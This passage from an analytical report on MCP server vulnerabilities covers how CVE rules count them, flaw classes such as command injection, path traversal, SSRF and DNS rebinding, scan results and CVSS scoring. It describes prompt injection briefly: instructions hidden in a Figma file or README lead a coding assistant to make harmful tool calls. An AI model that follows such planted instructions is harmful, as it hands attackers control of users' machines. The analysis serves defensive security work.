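LangFlow's missing login and Windsurf's missing approval step are faults in those two products, so these exceptions support the third premise and weaken Anthropic's conclusion less than they might seem to. That premise has a practical problem, because so many developers did not do the checking. ITPro reports that Anthropic has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters.

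### None, one or twelve

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* were in force in April. Rules 4.2.13 and 4.2.14 have the same text in that version as in the current one, so the revision does not change how a CNA should have counted the products. The last column shows the effect on Pico's total of roughly 40 CVEs, which most likely included ten from this disclosure.

| Reading | Rule | OX Security's 12 identifiers become | Pico's total becomes |
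|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is intended everywhere | 4.1.3.5 | 0 | About 30 |
| The SDKs are vulnerable and the products share their code | 4.2.13(1) | 1 | About 31 |
| Each product uses the SDK insecurely | 4.2.14(1) | 12 | About 40 |

A CNA would count zero vulnerabilities only if it treated everyone who can enter a command as an authorised user. It could defend that view for LiteLLM, where an attacker has to log in first, although permission to add a server doesn't necessarily include permission to control the host machine. The view is hard to defend for Langchain-Chatchat, because anyone could access its settings page.

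If developers who build on the SDKs inherit the flaw, as OX Security claims, it counts as one vulnerability. When the vulnerable code is in the SDKs and the products share it, the rules bar a CNA from assigning more than one identifier. The company attributes its CVEs to a "single root cause", but a single shared flaw should not have received ten of them. Including five earlier records that its advisory attributes to the same cause, among them those for MCP Inspector and the Cursor editor, would merge 17 identifiers into one.

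The third reading fits the facts best. Developers can use the function securely by setting the command in advance, so rule 4.2.14(1) requires an identifier for each vulnerable implementation. LiteLLM released a patched version without waiting for a change to the SDKs. Even a CNA that doubted the function could be used securely should have assigned separate identifiers, under 4.2.14(3).

Rule 4.1.3.2, which covers insecure defaults, is a poor fit for the SDKs' behaviour because the SDK has no default command; the developer always has to supply one. OX Security might argue that the behaviour is still an insecure default. Version 4.1.0 already recommended treating such defaults as vulnerabilities, and the rule now extends this to surprising or poorly documented ones. A command that runs even though the connection fails is certainly surprising.

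Once the research was public, rule 4.2.1.2 allowed a Root to review Anthropic's refusal. The OX Security advisory lists the SDKs among its rejected reports, with no identifier, and does not mention an appeal.

Even on the third reading, 12 is probably too low. LangFlow has no identifier, although the advisory describes almost the same flaw there as in Langchain-Chatchat. LettaAI has none either, while DocsGPT has one. If CNAs had applied the rule evenly to the products the advisory names, the count would be 14. The three unnamed products could raise it to 17 once they are disclosed.

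### Request forgery in five servers

A flaw is easier to count when it recurs without shared code. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported server-side request forgery, the type of flaw Markdownify had, in five MCP servers. The servers belong to Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five owners have fixed the flaw.

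The mistakes were similar but not identical. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the network address behind a request or restrict redirects. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched web content. One checked the domain against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any URL. Weaviate's fix restricted a setting to the addresses of Google's own services.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five reports are consistent with that, but he went looking for these cases, so they can't show how common the flaw is. A structural cause also doesn't make them one vulnerability, because under rule 4.2.13(2) products with separate vulnerable code should get separate identifiers. JPMorgan's server began as a copy of an AWS project, but the original never fetched URLs supplied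 by the caller, so the flaw arose after the copy and the AWS project doesn't have it.

Under the rules, each of the five flaws should therefore get its own identifier if its server is a publicly available product (4.2.10). Only Google's is confirmed (CVE-2026-14540, GitHub advisory GHSA-3x3x-8ffg-ghcv). Stanciuc mentions no identifier when describing the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes, and none is confirmed for the two public bodies. If the other four flaws have none, a count of CVEs would include only one of the five, although the owners accepted and fixed them all.

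Mohiuddin also says that five MCP servers run by US federal bodies have open findings. CNAs can assign identifiers to these findings before they are fixed (4.2.7).

### Hosted services

A flaw in a service that runs only on its operator's machines can have a CVE record, and the CVE Program has a tag for such records, "exclusively-hosted-service" (5.1.11.1). In practice the operator largely decides whether a record appears, because it often has the first opportunity to assign an identifier and can repair the service without telling customers to install anything. The rules recommend disclosing the flaw and assigning an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act (4.2.2.2), but the operator usually judges whether either condition is met. A flaw that nobody discloses can't have a record, because a CNA must reject an identifier whose vulnerability stays secret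 (4.2.4).

A flaw in a hosted service can be fixed without getting a vulnerability record. The web interface of LettaAI, a platform for building AI agents, offered only remote transports for MCP servers, but its backend also accepted stdio. OX Security's researchers altered a request to select stdio and ran commands on LettaAI's production machines. LettaAI fixed the hosted service, and the flaw has no CVE identifier.

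LettaAI's open-source code had the same flaw as its hosted service. People who run their own copy need to act, so the argument for leaving a hosted flaw unrecorded does not apply to them. DocsGPT also had a repaired website and an affected open-source version, but its flaw did get an identifier.

### Malicious packages

Under CVE rule 4.1.7, "general purpose deliberately malicious code" is not a vulnerability. Databases of malicious packages list it instead. A fake MCP server that steals passwords therefore does not add to the count of MCP vulnerabilities, however many people install it.

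OX Security submitted a harmless imitation of such a server to 11 MCP registries, the directories where developers look for servers, to test how easily one could spread. Nine registries accepted it. If the package had been real malware, it would have belonged in a malware database.

The exclusion has an exception. If an attacker inserts a back door into a legitimate server, a CNA may treat the altered product as vulnerable (4.1.8). Because this is optional, two CNAs could decide differently about the same kind of attack and both follow the rules.

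## Vulnerability classes

Most of the recorded flaws belong to classes much older than MCP. He and colleagues studied six of their records in detail and found that none required a new attack technique. MCP changes where the dangerous input comes from. A model generates the arguments for a tool call, sometimes after reading a web page or file that a stranger wrote, and the server runs the call with its own permissions.

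Most of these classes are taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without the check it needs. The place where the input enters is called the source, and the sensitive operation is called the sink. In an MCP server, the source is normally a tool argument. Each kind of sink needs its own check, so the flaw-finding program in *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for escaping before shell commands, validation before web requests, and conversion of file paths to a standard form before file access.

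### Command, argument and code injection

Many MCP tools are thin wrappers around existing programs such as git. Command injection arises when the server builds a command as text and passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Characters such as semicolons and quotation marks have special meaning in a shell, so an argument that contains them can end the intended command and start another.

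An example is CVE-2025-53967, a flaw that the security company Imperva found in the Framelink server for the design program Figma. The server had more than 600,000 downloads. According to Endor Labs, one function fetched data by building a command for the download program curl, and it inserted tool arguments into the command without escaping them. Instructions hidden in a Figma file or comment can lead a coding assistant to call the tool with an attacker's argument, so the attacker doesn't need to reach the server.

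In the stdio cases that OX Security published in April 2026, the attacker usually supplies the whole command instead of injecting text into an existing one. These cases still tend to appear under command injection in tallies.

Running a program without a shell prevents attacks that use the shell's special characters, but it still allows argument injection (CWE-88), because the program interprets its own arguments. Most command-line programs read a value that begins with a hyphen as an option. If a server passes on such a value in place of a name, the attacker can switch on features that the developer never intended to offer.

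MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025) describes an argument injection flaw in the MCP project's git server. Two tools passed their arguments straight to git, so an attacker could add an option that makes git write its output over an existing file. The fix rejects any argument that starts with a hyphen and uses git to check that other arguments are valid references, such as branch names. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes the same flaw in another git server, where three tools lacked the hyphen check.

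In code injection (CWE-94), the input ends up inside source code. Orval reads a description of a web API and generates a program that uses the API. It copied the description's summary field into the program without escaping it (CVE-2026-22785), so whoever wrote the description could add their own code. In SQL injection (CWE-89), the input ends up inside a database query.

### Path traversal

A file tool should usually be limited to one folder. Path traversal (CWE-22) occurs when the server doesn't check that the requested path is inside that folder, or checks the path in a different form from the one the operating system will use. A path that appears to be inside the folder can lead outside it through steps up to a parent folder ("../") or a symbolic link.

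CVE-2025-68145, in the MCP project's git server, was a simpler path-validation flaw. An operator could start the server with an option that restricted it to one repository, but the server didn't check the paths in later tool calls against that restriction, so an attacker could bypass it without disguising a path. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, the fix resolves both the permitted and requested paths before comparing them.

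A related flaw, CVE-2025-68143, let one tool create a repository anywhere on the machine. OSV (2025) lists it as CWE-22 as well. The maintainers removed the tool because the server is meant to work only with existing repositories.

### Server-side request forgery

Any tool that fetches an address on request can be vulnerable to server-side request forgery (CWE-918). CVE-2025-5276, in Markdownify, is an example. If the server runs on a laptop, an attacker may be able to reach other programs on the same machine and devices on the office network. If it runs in a company's cloud account, the attacker may be able to reach internal services that trust any request from inside.

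A check on an address is harder to write than a check for a hyphen, because the text of an address doesn't determine which machine will receive the request. Certain hostnames and redirects got past Markdownify's first fix.

### DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding affects servers that use HTTP on the user's own machine. Such a server often accepts requests without a login, on the assumption that only local programs can reach it. But a web browser is a local program too. Browsers normally stop a page from reading replies from any site but its own, and they identify a site by name, not by network address. The attack exploits that difference:

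1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain. The domain name points to the attacker's machine, with an instruction to remember this for only a few seconds.
2. The attacker changes the domain name to point to 127.0.0.1, the address by which every computer refers to itself.
3. The page sends another request to its own domain. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the MCP server on the user's machine.
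4. The browser still treats this as the same site, so the page can call the server's tools and read the results.

A server can detect DNS rebinding by checking the hostname in each request, which is the one the browser used to reach it. The official TypeScript SDK had this check but left it off by default until version 1.24.0 (CVE-2025-66414). The analysis in He et al. correctly describes a malicious page reaching a local server, but their case study describes the MCP client reconnecting to a changed address, which would be a different attack.

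DNS rebinding is often a way to reach another flaw. Endor Labs points out that a malicious website could use it to reach the Figma server's command injection vulnerability without involving the AI assistant.

### Missing authentication or authorisation

A server can fail to check who is making a request (missing authentication, CWE-306) or what that person may do (missing authorisation, CWE-862). He et al. give CVE-2025-8943 as an example. Flowise, a visual builder for AI applications, can run commands by design, but it did not sufficiently restrict who could run them.

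The transport matters more for missing authentication than for any other class. A stdio server normally has no login, but a server without one at a public web address would let anyone call its tools. A source code scanner may not be able to determine which case applies.

### Regular-expression denial of service

A regular expression is a pattern for matching text. When one way of matching fails, many engines go back and try another, and some patterns allow an enormous number of ways. For example, a pattern that accepts one or more groups of one or more letters can split a run of n letters in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is about 537 million for 30 letters. If the text ends in a character that doesn't fit, a simple engine may try them all before it reports no match. The server can't handle other requests in the meantime, but the attacker gains no data or control.

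CVE-2026-0621 is a flaw of this type (CWE-1333) in the TypeScript SDK's code for address templates. He and colleagues list versions up to and including 1.25.1 as affected, but also say that 1.25.1 contains the fix and recommend it. These statements conflict, and if the affected range is correct, anyone who installs 1.25.1 will still have the flaw.

### The published distributions

Shi and colleagues sorted their 53 vulnerabilities into seven classes, and He and colleagues sorted their 24 records into nine.

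| Class | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 (51%) | 7 (29%) |
| Path traversal | 9 (17%) | 5 (21%) |
| Remote code execution | Not a class | 4 (17%) |
| Unauthorised access | 6 (11%) | 2 (8%) |
| DNS rebinding | 4 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 (6%) | Not a class |
| Code injection | 2 (4%) | Not a class |
| SQL injection | 2 (4%) | Not a class |
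| Hard-coded credentials | Not a class | 1 (4%) |
| Regular-expression denial of service | Not a class | 1 (4%) |
| Cross-site scripting (script planted in a page) | Not a class | 1 (4%) |
| Other | Not a class | 1 (4%) |

Shi et al. classify 43 of 53 vulnerabilities (81%) as taint-style, a group made up of command injection, path traversal, request forgery, code injection and SQL injection. The closest figure from He et al. is 67%, for command injection, path traversal and remote code execution combined.

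Command injection also ranks first in two tallies that don't list the vulnerabilities they count. Its share is about 60% in Kjoelen's tally, "primarily CWE-77 and CWE-78" according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, and 43% in *MCP Security 2026*.

Command injection is more common than the tools' purposes would suggest. Shi and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers by their descriptions, then reviewed the categories by hand. Only 5% of the tools were for running terminal commands, while 15% were for accessing the web. Yet the 53 vulnerabilities include nine times as many command injections as request forgeries. One reason may be that developers also run commands in tools meant for other purposes. The Figma server's tool, for example, fetched designs by running a command, which users could not tell from its description.

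In the same study, an attacker triggers 40 of the 53 flaws during a tool call and the other 13 while the server registers its tools with the client, before the model has called any of them. Only ten of the 53 are not taint-style, so at least three of the flaws triggered during registration are taint-style.

### One flaw, three labels

Part of the gap between 51% and 29% comes from how vulnerabilities are labelled. Remote code execution, for instance, is the result of an attack rather than a mistake in the code, and command injection, code injection and missing authentication can all lead to it. The term suits a headline, such as the title of Tenable's (2025) account of the flaw in MCP Inspector, which begins "How Tenable Research Discovered a Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability". But using it as a category in a table of causes lowers the counts for the classes where those records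 belong.

Both Orval vulnerabilities are code injection, but He et al. list CVE-2026-22785 as command injection and CVE-2026-23947 as remote code execution. In the first, the generator copied a summary field into code without escaping it, and in the second it did the same with another field.

Sources classify CVE-2025-68144 in three different ways. Its CVE record lists it as argument injection (CWE-88), and NIST's NVD entry repeats that label and cites GitHub as its source. He et al. list it as command injection. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68144* calls it "Code Injection" in a title the page credits to a language model.

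"Command injection" is a defensible label here because the CWE list is a hierarchy, and argument injection is a narrower type of command injection (CWE-77), as is operating system command injection (CWE-78). GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* marks CWE-77 "Allowed-with-Review", which means that anyone classifying a flaw should first look for a more specific type. CVE-2025-68144, an argument injection flaw, therefore counts as command injection only if the tally includes narrower types beyond CWE-78. Kjoelen's wording, "primarily", doesn't make clear whether his does.

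The broader label may also have led to a wrong description. He et al. write that the flaw let an attacker run arbitrary shell commands, while the official record lists only overwriting files. The code that Endor Labs reproduces calls git through a Python library that doesn't use a shell by default, so the record is probably right. An attacker who overwrites a well-chosen file may still be able to run code, but that takes a further step.

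### Recoding the 24 records

The two studies become easier to compare if He et al.'s records are put into Shi et al.'s classes. This takes five changes:

1. Remove CVE-2025-68205, the Linux audio driver, which is the only record under "Other". This leaves 23.
2. Move the four remote code execution records to code injection. He et al.'s own table gives CWE-94 as the weakness behind that label.
3. Move CVE-2026-22785, the Orval flaw, from command injection to code injection. CVE-2025-68144 stays where it is, because Shi et al. have no class for argument injection.
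4. Move the hard-coded credential to unauthorised access, the nearest class. The cross-site scripting and regular-expression records have no equivalent.
5. For a fair comparison, keep only the ten genuine server flaws, since Shi et al. left out clients and SDKs.

| Class | Shi and colleagues, 53 | He and colleagues recoded, all 23 | Recoded, 10 servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 (51%) | 6 (26%) | 2 (20%) |
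| Code injection | 2 (4%) | 5 (22%) | 1 (10%) |
| Path traversal | 9 (17%) | 5 (22%) | 5 (50%) |
| SQL injection | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 (6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access | 6 (11%) | 3 (13%) | 1 (10%) |
| DNS rebinding | 4 (8%) | 2 (9%) | 1 (10%) |
| No matching class | 0 | 2 (9%) | 0 |
| **Taint-style in total** | 43 (81%) | 16 (70%) | 8 (80%) |

The taint-style shares for servers are now nearly identical, at 81% and 80%. The 80% figure is based on only ten records, so the close match is partly luck, but there is no longer any reason to think that the studies disagree. Across all 23 records, the share is 70%, or 78% if cross-site scripting and the regular-expression flaw are included. They arguably should be, since both involve unchecked input reaching a sensitive operation.

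The share of command injection falls from 29% as published to 26% after relabelling and 20% for servers alone, moving further from Shi et al.'s 51%. Adding code injection brings the full sets closer, to 55% and 48%, but the ten servers reach only 30%. Differences in labelling therefore explain some of the gap between the full sets, while restricting the comparison to servers widens it.

The remaining difference is which flaws each team had. If half of all server flaws were command injections, a random ten would include two or fewer about 5% of the time, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. Two of the five path traversal records also come from one product, the git server. He et al.'s search results also appear to have been cut off, which probably removed command injections. CVE-2025-53967, the Figma flaw, is missing from their 24 entries and would have come after the last one in their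 order. Shi et al.'s figure of about half is the better estimate for servers up to February 2026. The April disclosures from OX Security would raise that figure for MCP software in general.

He et al.'s table also contradicts their conclusion that flaws in clients and SDKs tend to involve unauthorised access, hard-coded credentials, DNS rebinding and cross-site scripting, rather than the input-handling mistakes found in servers. Eight of the 13 client and SDK records in the table are command injection or remote code execution.

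### Risky calls, confirmed flaws and disclosed ones

A disclosed flaw is one that somebody found, reported and published. Code scans look for flaws directly, so they could show whether the disclosed ones are typical, but their results come in different units, such as risky calls or confirmed flaws. For example, Markdownify's web page tool makes a risky call because it fetches any address it receives. This became a confirmed flaw when a researcher found that the tool accepted internal addresses, and a disclosed flaw when Snyk published it. The tool would still make the risky call even after a perfect fix.

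Endor Labs reported that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations contain calls that risk path traversal. It also found functions related to code injection in 67%, command injection in 34%, and cross-site scripting, SQL injection and open redirects in 5% to 7% each. Its announcement of the original research described the 82% more carefully, as servers that "use sensitive APIs that require careful security controls". The 82% mainly measures how many MCP servers handle files, and neither account reports a test of whether the calls were exploitable.

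*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 Python servers from GitHub for patterns of weakness instead of single functions. It used the analysis programs CodeQL and Joern on every server, and on some it also used a Cisco scanner, limited to five files per repository. It found at least one weakness in 191 of the servers (86%) and 15,962 matches in all. Missing authorisation made up 30% of the matches, exposure of sensitive information 16%, missing authentication 15%, improper authentication 7% and SQL injection 7%.

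The paper doesn't report how many of these matches are real flaws. The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft the Joern queries and revised them until they ran without errors, which tests the syntax more than the results. The abstract calls the matches "exploitable weaknesses", but the methods section calls them candidates. The researchers must have confirmed some, because they sent maintainers reports with a working demonstration for each vulnerability.

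The total also depends heavily on what counts as one finding. Missing authorisation accounts for about 4,850 matches in 154 servers, or more than 30 per server. Most people would say a server that never checks authorisation has one design fault, but it can produce a match in every function. If the server uses stdio, the lack of checks may not be a fault.

Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent based on Google's Gemini to flag 17,558 possible vulnerabilities in about 19,000 repositories. A second pass with the same model reduced these to just over 15,000. They gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to another agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They reviewed those 438 manually and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

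Most of the rejected findings described real code but missed its context. In some, the agent had found an SQL injection that allowed changes to a database, which the server already allowed by design. In others, only someone with direct access to a stdio server could exploit the flaw, and that person would already have more serious attacks available. The researchers had told the agents to ignore missing authentication, because most MCP servers leave it out, but about 17% of the findings still reported it.

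Of the 93 confirmed flaws, 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% remote code execution, 19% path traversal and 7.5% authentication bypass. Remote code execution is an outcome rather than a type of flaw, and the researchers say it often resulted from command injection in a wrapper around a command-line program.

Oliveira and Fiser made a unit error in their estimate for all 19,000 repositories. The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled candidates, but Oliveira and Fiser multiplied this percentage by the number of repositories to get about 770. They should have multiplied it by the 15,000 candidates from which they drew the sample, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The 93 flaws were in 68 repositories, so 610 flaws would be in roughly 450 repositories at most, or a little over 2% of the total. If the second agent wrongly discarded 40% of the real flaws, which is their worst case, the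 figure rises to about 750 repositories. Their published range is 600 to 1,650.

| Source | What it examined | What one finding is | Accuracy check | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | 2,614 implementations | A program that uses a risky function | None reported | File operations, in 82% of programs |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers | A match for a weakness pattern | No figure | Missing authorisation, 30% of matches |
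| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories, then 2,287 candidates | A flaw that a person judged exploitable | Manual review of 438 | SQL injection, 26% of flaws |
| Shi and colleagues | NVD entries and GitHub issues | A published flaw | Two authors selected the NVD entries; manual review of issues | Command injection, 51% of flaws |

Each row has a different leading class, and in two of them the unit counted is enough to explain which class leads. File operations lead Endor Labs' list because they are very common, though usually harmless. Missing authorisation leads Kumar et al.'s list because scanners count every missing check, while a CVE record requires someone to argue that the missing check matters.

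SQL injection makes up 26% of the confirmed flaws in the sweep but only 4% of the published ones. This gap is harder to explain away, since both of the lower rows count flaws. The most likely reason is that the sweep included less popular projects. It covered every repository that could be found, whereas Shi et al. took their GitHub issues from 100 popular projects, and a CVE record exists only if someone requests one. Database servers with few users could easily have flaws that nobody reports. Researchers may also look for command injection first because it gives an attacker control of the whole machine. If either explanation is right, the published record understates SQL injection and overstates command injection, at least relative to the average server.

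Every repository in Kumar et al.'s scan had more than 100 stars on GitHub. By contrast, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of an MCP registry, found that the median server has one star and that 7,156 have none. The scan's results therefore describe the software that people are most likely to install, which may be more useful to know, but they don't describe MCP servers in general.

The census scanned the code of 14,353 servers and handled false alarms better than the earlier scans. For each class, it reports the share of servers with a match and a lower share corrected for the scanner's precision (the proportion of matches that are correct). It still describes the findings as "risk indicators from static patterns, not verified exploits".

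Precision doesn't measure how many flaws a scanner misses. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) tests this by counting how many of 32 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities are found by a new tool, by CodeQL and by the simpler scanner Semgrep. The cases include flaws both in what a server receives and in what it returns to the model. None of the scans in the table were tested this way, so the number of flaws they missed is unknown. Oliveira and Fiser could only assume that their second agent caught between 60% and 100% of flaws.

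The surest way to confirm that a match is a real flaw is to trigger it. *VIPER-MCP* traces tool arguments to sensitive operations in the code, identifies the tool through which an attacker could reach each operation, and then tries to exploit the flaw on a running server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tests servers on the open internet without examining their source code. It tested 414 of its 640 confirmed servers and registered 68 vulnerabilities as GitHub advisories, some of which may have no CVE identifier.

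## Severity scores and who assigns them

He and colleagues rate 14 of their 24 records Critical, seven High, two Medium and one Low, so 87.5% are Critical or High. They call that share high relative to typical CVEs, but they don't give the source of the ratings. Their records include the three flaws in mcp-server-git, the MCP project's git server, all rated Critical. GitHub, NVD and GitLab have each scored the same three flaws, and only one of their nine scores is Critical.

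Under CVSS, a score from 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or above is Critical. Most of the disagreement about the git server's severity comes from a few judgements that CVSS requires and that are hard to make when the attacker reaches the flaw through an AI model.

### Scoring an attack that goes through a model

CVSS was designed around an attacker who sends something to a program. With prompt injection, the attacker may do no more than write a repository's README file. A coding assistant's model then makes the harmful call when a user asks the assistant to look at that repository.

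A scorer first has to choose an attack vector, mainly between "network" and "local". A stdio server accepts no network connections, but the hostile text may well come from the web. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack is local if the victim opens a malicious document in a program on their own machine. A README that an assistant opens looks much like that document, but all three scorers chose "network" for all three flaws.

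User interaction is harder to score because the user asked for something, but not for the harmful call. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". Version 4.0 splits "required" into "passive", for someone who takes part without knowing it, and "active", for someone who must take a specific, deliberate action. Asking for a summary of a repository seems passive. But an agent that works through a queue of bug reports overnight may need no user at all, even though the server's code is the same.

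The scorer also rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is whether an attacker can read data, change it or make it unavailable. In version 4.0, the scorer rates these twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", the ones reached through it. In version 3.1, the scorer rates them once, then records whether the harm crosses into another security authority (the "scope"). An MCP server often has little data of its own, because its purpose is to reach files and services elsewhere. A scorer can therefore assign nearly all of the harm either to the server or to the systems reached through it.

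### CVE-2025-68144, from Medium to Critical

This is the argument injection flaw that lets an attacker make git overwrite a file. GitHub, the CNA, supplied a version 4.0 score in the official record, which MITRE publishes. NVD added a version 3.1 score later. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVE records, shows the inputs for both:

| Judgement | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | NVD, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
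| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | None |
| User interaction | Passive | Required |
| Harm to the server | None | Integrity high, availability low |
| Harm to other systems | Integrity high, availability low | None (scope unchanged) |
| Score | 6.3 Medium | 7.1 High |

GitHub and NVD agree about how the attack works and how much damage it does, and disagree only about where the damage falls. GitHub assigns it to subsequent systems, which lowers the score because CVSS 4.0 gives much less weight to harm there. Under CVSS 3.1, the same choice would have raised the score. If NVD had marked the scope as changed, its score would have been 8.2 instead of 7.1.

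NVD's reading is probably better for a stdio server, since the server and the files it can overwrite normally belong to the same user account. GitHub's is easier to defend if the server can access a shared drive or a remote repository.

The other judgements matter about as much. When the scope is unchanged, version 3.1 adds an impact subscore to an exploitability subscore and rounds the sum up to one decimal place. For this flaw the subscores are about 4.2 and 2.8, and their unrounded sum is 7.05, which gives a score of 7.1. A local attack vector would reduce exploitability to 1.8 and the total to 6.1, which is Medium. If no user interaction were required, exploitability would rise to 3.9 and the total to 8.2. To rate the flaw Critical, a scorer would have to choose both no user interaction and a changed scope, which gives 9.3, and none of the three scorers chose both.

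Press reports gave a different score, 8.1, which seems to be a mistake. The Hacker News (2026) lists CVE-2025-68144 at 8.1 under CVSS version 3 and 6.4 under version 4, and CVE-2025-68145 at 7.1 and 6.3. The GitHub and GitLab records assign each pair of scores to the other flaw. Someone most likely swapped them while compiling the list.

He and colleagues repeat the swapped scores in their bibliography entries for MITRE's records. In the text, they write that CVE-2025-68144 "is rated Critical", although the score of 8.1 in their own reference would make it High.

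### The other two git server flaws

CVE-2025-68143 let a tool create a repository anywhere on the machine. CVE-2025-68145 let tool calls escape the one repository to which an operator had restricted the server. The scores for all three flaws are:

| Flaw | GitHub, 4.0 | NVD, 3.1 | GitLab, 3.1 | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | 6.5 Medium | 8.8 High | 8.8 High | Critical |
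| CVE-2025-68144 | 6.3 Medium | 7.1 High | 7.1 High | Critical |
| CVE-2025-68145 | 6.4 Medium | 9.1 Critical | 8.1 High | Critical |

Intruder's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) shows how much lower a version 4.0 score can be depending on which systems are harmed. GitHub gave that flaw the highest rating for all three kinds of harm and described an easy attack that needs no privileges, but the score is only 6.5 because GitHub assigned all of the harm to subsequent systems. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) uses the same version 3.1 inputs as NVD, and GitLab does the same for CVE-2025-68144, so the GitLab and NVD scores match for both flaws.

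The two differ only on CVE-2025-68145, and only on whether the attack requires user interaction. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists it as required. NVD lists it as not required, according to the copy of its data at GCVE (2025), and this difference raises the score by a full point, making the flaw Critical.

NVD's choice is hard to reconcile with its scores for the other two flaws, which it marked as requiring user interaction. The same researcher reported all three, and an attacker reaches all three through the model. Their CVSS 3.1 scores would be 8.8, 7.1 and 8.1, with none Critical, if all three require user interaction, or 9.8, 8.2 and 9.1, with two Critical, if none does. Either approach is defensible, but NVD mixed them and rated exactly one flaw Critical.

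CISA's assessment of CVE-2025-68145 gives NVD some support, because CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attack. CISA had judged that an attacker could not automate an attack on Markdownify's request forgery flaw, which is also reached through the model.

Another reason to doubt that CVE-2025-68145 is the worst of the three is that it matters only if the operator started the server with the option that restricts it to one repository. Without that option, the server can already open any repository that its process can reach. The flaw is serious for operators who relied on the restriction, but it gave an attacker no more access than the default setup does. CISA called the technical impact "partial". Cyata, which found the flaws, claims in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* that they "work on any configuration out of the box", which isn't true of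 CVE-2025-68145.

### The distribution for the 24 records

If the 24 records were a random sample from a larger population of MCP vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 would be about 69% to 96%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula for small samples.

But the interval reflects only sampling error, and it is valid only if the sample is random and each rating is correct. The sample isn't random, because the search results were probably cut short and include only flaws for which somebody requested an identifier. The ratings are also unreliable, because a record can move to a different severity band even when the flaw hasn't changed.

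Published scores can replace the paper's ratings for the three git server flaws. Two other ratings match the paper's own references, which list CVE-2025-66414, the DNS rebinding flaw in the TypeScript SDK, as High with a score of 8.1, and CVE-2026-0621, the regular-expression flaw, as High without a number. Those two ratings can stay unchanged, as can the other 19, for which the paper gives no scores.

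The best available comparison comes from *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a study of security fixes that credit AI coding tools. Its reference group was 13,199 other advisories that GitHub had reviewed. The last row of the table gives their severity.

| Ratings used for the three git flaws | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
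| He and colleagues, as published | 14 (58%) | 7 (29%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| NVD, CVSS 3.1 | 12 (50%) | 9 (37.5%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| GitLab, CVSS 3.1 | 11 (46%) | 10 (42%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | 11 (46%) | 7 (29%) | 5 (21%) | 1 (4%) | 18 (75%) |
| *GitHub's reviewed advisories* | 10.9% | 39.4% | 41.5% | 8.2% | 50.3% |

Choosing a different scorer for three records can move the headline share by 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as the confidence interval's half-width of 13 points. With GitHub's scores, the interval falls to between 55% and 88%. Removing the Linux audio driver matters less, leaving 20 or 21 severe records out of 23 (87% or 91%), depending on whether the paper had counted it as severe.

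The MCP records' higher headline share comes entirely from Critical ratings, which are more than five times as common as in the reference group. High ratings are less common. Of the three Critical ratings that can be checked, two are higher than any of the published scores.

The reference group isn't a perfect match for the MCP records. Segal and colleagues weighted its months to match their own advisories with AI-credited fixes, 92% of which date from 2026, while 17 of the 24 MCP records have 2025 numbers. But advisory severity would have to vary a lot from year to year to explain a gap this large.

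The mixture of CVSS versions may matter more. About a quarter of the reference advisories have only a version 4.0 score. If version 4.0 lowers other advisories' scores as much as it lowered those of the git server flaws, the reference group looks less severe than it would if every advisory had been scored under version 3.1.

Severity also leaves out how likely an attack is, which the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates separately. In October 2026, according to GCVE's copy of the EPSS data, CVE-2025-68145 had a 7% chance of being exploited within 30 days, higher than 94% of CVEs. The median in the reference group was about 0.3%. The flaw may therefore deserve attention even if its severity is Medium.

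### When NVD stops scoring

Second scores from NVD will be less common in future. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to score every CVE, even when the CNA had already scored it. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this and would limit enrichment, the work of adding scores and product names, to priority records.

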